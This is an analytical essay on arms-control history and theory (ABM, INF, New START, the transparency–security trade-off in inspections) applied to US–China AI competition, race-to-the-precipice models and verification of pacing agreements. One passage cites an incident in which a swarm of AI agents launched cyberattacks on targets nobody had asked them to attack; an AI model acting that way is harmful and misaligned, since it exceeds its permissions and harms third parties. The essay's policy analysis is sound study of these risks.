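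The United States and the Soviet Union were both still seeking an advantage when they signed the ABM Treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the treaty. Two rivals can sign the same treaty for different reasons, provided each prefers it to having no treaty.

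Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the agreements to improvements in satellite surveillance after 1964, when talks on a similar freeze had failed. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Work had been under way for several years. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

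The two countries kept observing the interim agreement for years after it expired in 1977. The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning an agreement, not yet carried out, that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But a month before the withdrawal the two countries had agreed to cut their deployed warheads, so the end of the treaty did not immediately start a race. Vladimir Putin later presented new Russian weapons as a way to defeat American defences, which is some evidence of a delayed reaction.

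### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded by planning to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe and offering to negotiate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

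Satellites could not reliably track these missiles, which moved on trucks and could travel at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Soviet officials thought inspectors would use the visits to study other weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

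In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for close inspection of a single missile factory. They also devised a sensor for its exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing details of permitted ones. Each country could then station inspectors at one factory in the other country and send others to declared sites at short notice. Some cheating remained possible, but both sides thought the chance of detection was high enough.

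Coe and Vaynman use the two rounds to test their theory, and the new sensor fits it well. The comparison is harder to interpret on the Soviet side because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the rounds. NATO had also started deploying its missiles in 1983, which gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a ban. These two changes and better inspections all came within four years, and any of them might have been necessary.

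The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile from 2008. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Detection can deter cheating only if it leads to a response, so a six-year delay in making an accusation helps a cheat almost as much as slow inspections would.

### Why inspection can be too dangerous to accept

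Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare, because a state can let inspectors in. Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose that a deal is worth 2 units more to a state than having no deal, that acquiring a new weapon would be worth 12 more than having no deal, and that each attempt to build it costs 0.1. An attempt succeeds with probability λ before the other side can react. If it fails, monitors notice it with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, the state keeps the deal if:

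2[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ 12λ − 0.1

The left side is the expected loss from ending the deal, which can follow either a detected failure or a success, since a successful attempt also reveals the cheating. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, monitors must detect at least 21% of failed attempts. That minimum rises to 50% if the chance of success is 10%, and to 82% if it is 15%.

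More inspection can also undermine a deal, because inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, their own government may do better by attacking, or by arming to exploit what it now knows, than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose the deal stops being worth keeping once inspections are thorough enough to notice 60% of failed attempts. A deal is then possible when an attempt has a 10% chance of success, but at 15% no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

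The trade-off is milder when the banned activity is large, slow and separate from other secrets. A ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons requires inspecting a few big plants. Checking that nobody turns existing material into bombs could require access to many military bases. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters more when the other side has none. Deep disarmament may therefore be harder to verify than arms control.

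Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would see the other arm at once and could respond as well as it could have without the deal. This seems to contradict Fearon's draft, in which no agreement can hold arms below the level where both states would stop arming. But Coe and Vaynman's argument fits a promise not to acquire a new weapon better than a promise to destroy old ones, because a state that has scrapped its arsenal is less able to respond to cheating than it would have been without the deal.

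The evidence extends beyond the two Cold War negotiations to the period between the world wars, when governments limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Conscription let France or Germany expand an army quickly, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies had verified limits on Germany after 1919, but only by close supervision. Britain would not accept such supervision because inspectors would have found how low its stocks of war material were, and French leaders might then have doubted its promise to defend them.

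Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly one side can misread the other's reasons for obstructing inspections. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and its intelligence officers had penetrated the inspection teams. Many officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and it helped lead to the invasion of 2003.

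Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause that spending, since domestic pressure or a wish for superiority could have kept it high even if inspections had been harmless. Officials' papers are also an imperfect measure of the trade-off, because negotiators who want to refuse a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspectors would be spies. The theory is most convincing where officials raised the danger in private, as the CIA did in 1951. It is least complete in explaining why agreements end, since Japan left the naval treaties without any change in monitoring.

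### When the answer itself is dangerous

Baliga and Sjöström use a simpler model to show a further problem. A small country, B, decides how much to invest in a weapon, and investing more makes it more likely to succeed. A large country, A, sees how much B invests but not whether it succeeds, and decides whether to attack. B can show A whether it has the weapon, but cannot fake the evidence.

If A is known to be fearful and to attack only to remove a threat, B gains by proving that it is unarmed. A would take a refusal to do so as a sign that B had the weapon. If A is known to be greedy and to attack only a weak victim, B gains by revealing a weapon, and A would take silence as a sign of weakness. In both cases, even without compulsory inspections, A learns whether B is armed.

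B can keep secret whether it is armed only if it does not know whether A is greedy or fearful. Suppose a greedy A attacks when the chance that B is armed is below 30%, and a fearful A attacks when that chance is above 60%. If B invests enough to have a 30% chance of being armed and reveals nothing, neither kind of A attacks.

Now suppose that inspectors always reveal the truth, and B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A is greedy. A fearful A attacks if B is armed, and a greedy A attacks if B is unarmed, so B faces a 75% chance of attack if it is armed and a 25% chance if it is not. B does best not to invest in weapons, but it faced no chance of attack when its arsenal was uncertain. If the chance that A is greedy were three in four, B would do best to arm, so inspections could lead B to build the weapons they were meant to prevent.

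The sensor that helped the INF Treaty would solve Coe and Vaynman's problem, since it revealed little besides compliance. It would not help B here, because a greedy attacker wants to know whether B is complying. Ambiguity protects B only if the doubt falls in a range that deters a greedy rival without frightening a fearful one. If the fearful kind attacked at 20% instead of 60%, no investment would keep B safe from both. B's government must also judge those limits correctly, which makes ambiguity risky to rely on. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam may have wanted such doubt, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence he was trying to deter Iran this way.

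### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make most of the cuts depend on its answer. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps, including the destruction of nuclear artillery shells, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

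Bush made these cuts without a treaty or inspections, although artillery warheads are small and easy to hide. The cuts resemble Plous's proposal for a series of unconditional initiatives, except that Bush took several large steps at once. But the payoffs had changed too, so this was not an escape through belief alone. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved that July, and American short-range missiles in Germany would now have landed on countries that were no longer enemies. After the failed coup in Moscow in August, American officials also feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their use, so the cuts were not the kind of risky gesture that reassures a suspicious rival in Kydd's theory.

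Russia never gave a full account of what it had destroyed, and the American government has since accused it of keeping warheads that it promised to eliminate. Because the promise did not provide for inspections, the charge could not be proved or disproved.

### New START and the year after it

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. It also limited each side to 800 launchers, including those not in use, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the true total could be higher than 1,550. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

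In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* criticises the Biden administration for doing so unconditionally, when it might have offered a shorter extension in return for talks on Russia's short-range and newly developed weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's information exchange but said it would keep to the limits. The two countries had already abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

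In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American answer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead, which *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Cyprus Mail 2026) treats as a rejection. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that true arms control had to include China (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

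Little has followed New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports for a Russian state broadcaster that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, claimed in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. This is only Russia's version. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

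On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) argue that two-country treaties no longer suffice because of China's arsenal, which they expect to reach 1,500 warheads by 2035.

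The trade-off gives China another reason to hesitate. Weisiger points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that relatively small forces are harder to monitor without making them less secure. A country with a few hundred warheads depends more on hiding them than a country with thousands does, and inspections that revealed their locations could make a first strike possible.

Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a way round this. All three countries would pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers. All are already under that number, so none would have to make cuts, and the launchers can be counted by satellite. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this deal needs no inspectors. Lewis concedes that the rules fit China awkwardly because of its empty silos, and that a limit on launchers would not stop it from adding warheads. The interim agreement of 1972 had the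 same weakness. A pledge that allows time for talks would still be worth having if no government responds by putting many more warheads on each missile.

### Cause or symptom?

Sceptics say that treaties succeed only when states no longer wish to race. Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree to it. NIPP (2026), which cites Gray, doubts that hostile opponents will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms-control process. Washington's long delay in publicly accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty supports that complaint, although American officials did challenge the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

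The cuts of 1991 fit the sceptics' view best. The INF Treaty partly fits it, since the Soviet Union was changing under Gorbachev. Japan's exit from the naval treaties also shows that limits do not survive a change in a state's aims. The agreements of 1972 fit poorly. Nixon signed them less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, while Soviet ships were supplying the country, and both sides went on adding warheads. The rush to build cruisers after 1922 also suggests that the navies still wanted to compete, since states that had lost interest in racing would have had little reason to shift their effort to weapons the treaty did not limit. Such substitution is evidence that a limit had some effect, though it also means that total spending fell by less than spending on the limited weapons.

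A better test would look for changes in monitoring while hostility stayed the same. The failed freeze of 1964 and the successful agreement of 1972 come close, but the Soviet Union also caught up with the United States in launchers between those years, which made equal limits easier to accept. Domestic politics may provide other cases. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. Researchers could compare changes of leader that led to agreements with similar changes that did not, and check whether military plans had shrunk before the talks began.

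New START's expiry offers the opposite kind of test. The treaty could be extended only once, so its 2021 extension fixed its end date before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If the treaty was holding the two arsenals down, both should now start to exceed its limits, even if relations get no worse. If the limits only matched what the United States and Russia already preferred, both arsenals should stay near them. New missiles are a poor measure, because Sentinel and Sarmat are years late for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Warheads returned from storage to existing missiles would be a better measure, but outsiders may find them hard to count without inspections.

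## Does competition in artificial intelligence fit the model?

American officials often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China. By the definition used for warships and missiles, the competition is an arms race only if each side acquires military capability partly because the other does. Even deciding which capability to measure is hard in AI.

### What x and y would be

Computing capacity is the easiest quantity to measure, because large data centres are visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia for the research institute Epoch AI. They used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its AI buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a standard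 Nvidia chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, though two others may match or slightly exceed it.

Other measures give very different gaps. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the output of the two chip companies. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count data centres of every kind, and the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, gives the lag between the best models:

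| Measure | American lead |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 compared with Horinger | About 14 times the computing capacity |
| Nvidia's chip output compared with Huawei's | About 25 times the computing capacity |
| All data centres at the end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts to just over 24, or about 2.3 times |
| Best AI models | Three to six months, stretching to nine |

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier partly by using American technology. Parekh lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own models. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the foreign computing capacity China rents in 2026 equals about a million H100s. That is nearly as much as Colossus 2 has.

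Copying also makes it harder to tell whether one country is reacting to the other. A new American AI model, unlike a new missile, can help Chinese developers improve their own. The two countries' AI capabilities could therefore rise together even if neither government feared the other.

### Military programmes and commercial products

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, about 1.4% of what the United States spent on its military in 2025. This is only a rough guide to spending on AI, because it includes drones and other vehicles and leaves out AI in other programmes. China publishes no comparable figure. The American military uses a system called Maven to find possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, and in September 2025 they paraded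 drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. These programmes could be part of an arms race in the ordinary sense, but without Chinese budgets nobody can estimate how strongly either side reacts to the other.

Most AI development is commercial, which weakens the analogy with Richardson's equations. The fatigue coefficient reflects the burden of arms, which slows their growth. A popular AI model earns money that its developer can spend on the next one, so the coefficient for AI could be close to zero or negative. Computing capacity would then grow even if the defence coefficients were zero. American AI companies also compete with each other, and would continue to do so if China stopped competing.

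Commercial models still have military uses. In cybersecurity, for example, the same model may help both attackers and defenders. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the two sides' investment in AI and finds that they settle at an equilibrium from any starting point, provided there is only one equilibrium and each side's best response has a limit. This equilibrium is costly but stable, like Richardson's armed equilibrium. Attackers may prefer it to a world in which nobody attacks, so it is not necessarily a strategic trap.

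### Do the two governments answer each other?

American documents name the rival openly. The White House began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan called for tighter export controls. China's State Council was less direct. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and cited the strategies of "major developed countries" as a reason to act.

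Export controls provide clearer evidence of a response. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses. It tightened the rules in December 2024, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In November 2026 the Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to chips, including those in data centres abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own.

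Controls of this kind work differently from a larger fleet. In Richardson's terms, the United States is trying to raise China's fatigue coefficient by making computing capacity more expensive. But the controls may also add to China's grievances and strengthen its case for making its own chips. It is uncertain how much the controls contributed to Huawei's growth, because China was already aiming for self-sufficiency in chips in 2015.

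### Objections to the arms-race label

Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military spending on AI was too small and growing too slowly to count as an arms race. The American request for AI funding for 2026 was larger, but still a small part of the military budget. Scharre still saw a danger, because fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to deploy systems before testing them properly. That is a security dilemma over safety standards, and it could arise even if spending stayed flat.

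In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capability a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that a small lead in AI models does not obviously produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

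Calling the competition a race may also help to create one. Some people argue that their country should be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) respond that these people overestimate the benefits of being first and that their argument makes the opponent more likely to race. This is a strong objection to inferring hostile intent from a rival's investment in a general-purpose technology. But the security dilemma can still apply, because it requires only that one side's progress frighten the other, whatever its purpose.

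The race also has more than two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. It warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that risk unless both also controlled their own companies and the other countries agreed.

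### Racing to the precipice

The formal models are mainly about safety. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that differ in capability and each choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, in which everyone gets 0. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, so *e* measures enmity.

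Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the other can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore prefers to undercut the leader when:

s > Δ/e

The leader loses if its safety level exceeds Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead. If *e* is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 25% with a lead of 0.6 and 75% with a lead of 0.2.

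More information can raise the risk of disaster in this model. If there are two teams, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds when each team can see both capabilities. The chance is one-half when neither team knows even its own capability, because neither can tell how close the race is. If there were five teams and none knew any capabilities, the chance would be 80%.

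By this logic, China's shortage of computing capacity should weaken the pressure on American developers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. But the relevant lead is in capability, and that lead is a matter of months.

The gap may also increase the pressure on the side that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk that reached at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. The researchers link unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. However, each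 participant bore the risk privately, so the experiment left out the reason for caution that both sides would have if a disaster harmed everyone.

### Which game are they playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, and safety work slows capability, so each country does only the minimum. Under this formula alone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose that a country reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If ψ is 1.5, both countries get −5 by racing and −3 by slowing together, so both would be better off with mutual restraint. If ψ is 0.5, they get 5 by racing and 3 by slowing together, so they have no reason to want mutual restraint unless they also fear a disaster.

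The danger of disaster can turn the same contest into a different game. Suppose each country that races adds *L* to the expected loss that both would suffer. These are A's payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −6 − *L* |
| **A races** | 4 − *L* | −2*L* |

If *L* is below 4, A races whatever B does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *L* is between 4 and 6, each prefers to do what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. If *L* is above 6, each would pause even if the other raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out similar thresholds in a fuller model of two states choosing to race or pause. It also cites Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, who consider the race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because racing raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control.

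In the Cold War, the most important beliefs were about what the other side wanted. Governments competing in AI also disagree about *L*, which concerns the technology. If A thinks *L* is 5 and B thinks it is 2, B will race whatever A promises. Evidence of danger that both sides accept could do more than promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

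Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could bring their estimates of *L* closer if each believes the other's reports. But when their leaders met in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither statement shows whether its speaker would hold back if the other did.

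### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any state that comes close to dominating the others through AI to face sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. If every state knows this, none should make the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

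The nuclear comparison is misleading on crisis stability. Nuclear deterrence is safest when each side can wait and still retaliate, but sabotage works only if it comes before the rival succeeds. A government that thinks its chance is about to disappear has a reason to attack early, as Greece had before the new Ottoman dreadnoughts were due to arrive. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the point at which AI starts improving itself rapidly would be a poor trigger for sabotage, since rivals might not recognise it in time. Projects can also rent computing capacity abroad, so an attack on a Chinese project might have to hit a data centre in a third country.

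### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow", and asks the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate pause. The situation it describes fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and tools for checking compliance could help in both.

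Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposed legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and he wants to keep export controls. He therefore favours mutual slowing but not equality with China, which limits what he could offer Beijing.

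Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this is too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group's model also gives a sense of how much each measure would delay:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
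|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days, if kept up | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one of Anthropic's large training runs | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These are results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

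He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles Kydd's account of reassurance, in which a state takes a moderate risk that a greedy state would avoid. A lead of several months could help here, because it lets the United States pause briefly without falling behind. But Chinese leaders would have to see that the pause was real, and they might suspect that research was continuing in secret.

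### What could be checked

Countries could use satellite images to check a limit on very large data centres, but the estimates are imprecise. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the method could reveal a Chinese data centre the size of Colossus but not one that exceeded a cap by a third. The images also do not show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a country can use chips abroad. Outsiders could not see whether researchers were observing a waiting period, because it restricts which model they use.

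Amodei's evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could check that a company was observing a waiting period, but in a foreign company they would also see its methods. The same trade-off between transparency and security obstructed weapons inspections. Letting American evaluators into American companies is much easier than letting them into Chinese ones.

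The promise Trump and Xi made in November is even harder to check. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Software that waits for an officer's approval may look the same from outside as software that does not. The promise concerns crisis stability rather than the amount of military AI, and the word "major" leaves room for autonomy in smaller actions.

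Even good verification might fail near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification can stabilize the early stages, when neither side is close to a usable AGI. But if a government later learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The proposed remedy is to share the prize, which would reduce the loss from coming second. However, a winner that could dominate its rival could also break a promise to share, so the agreement would have to bind both sides before either became that powerful.
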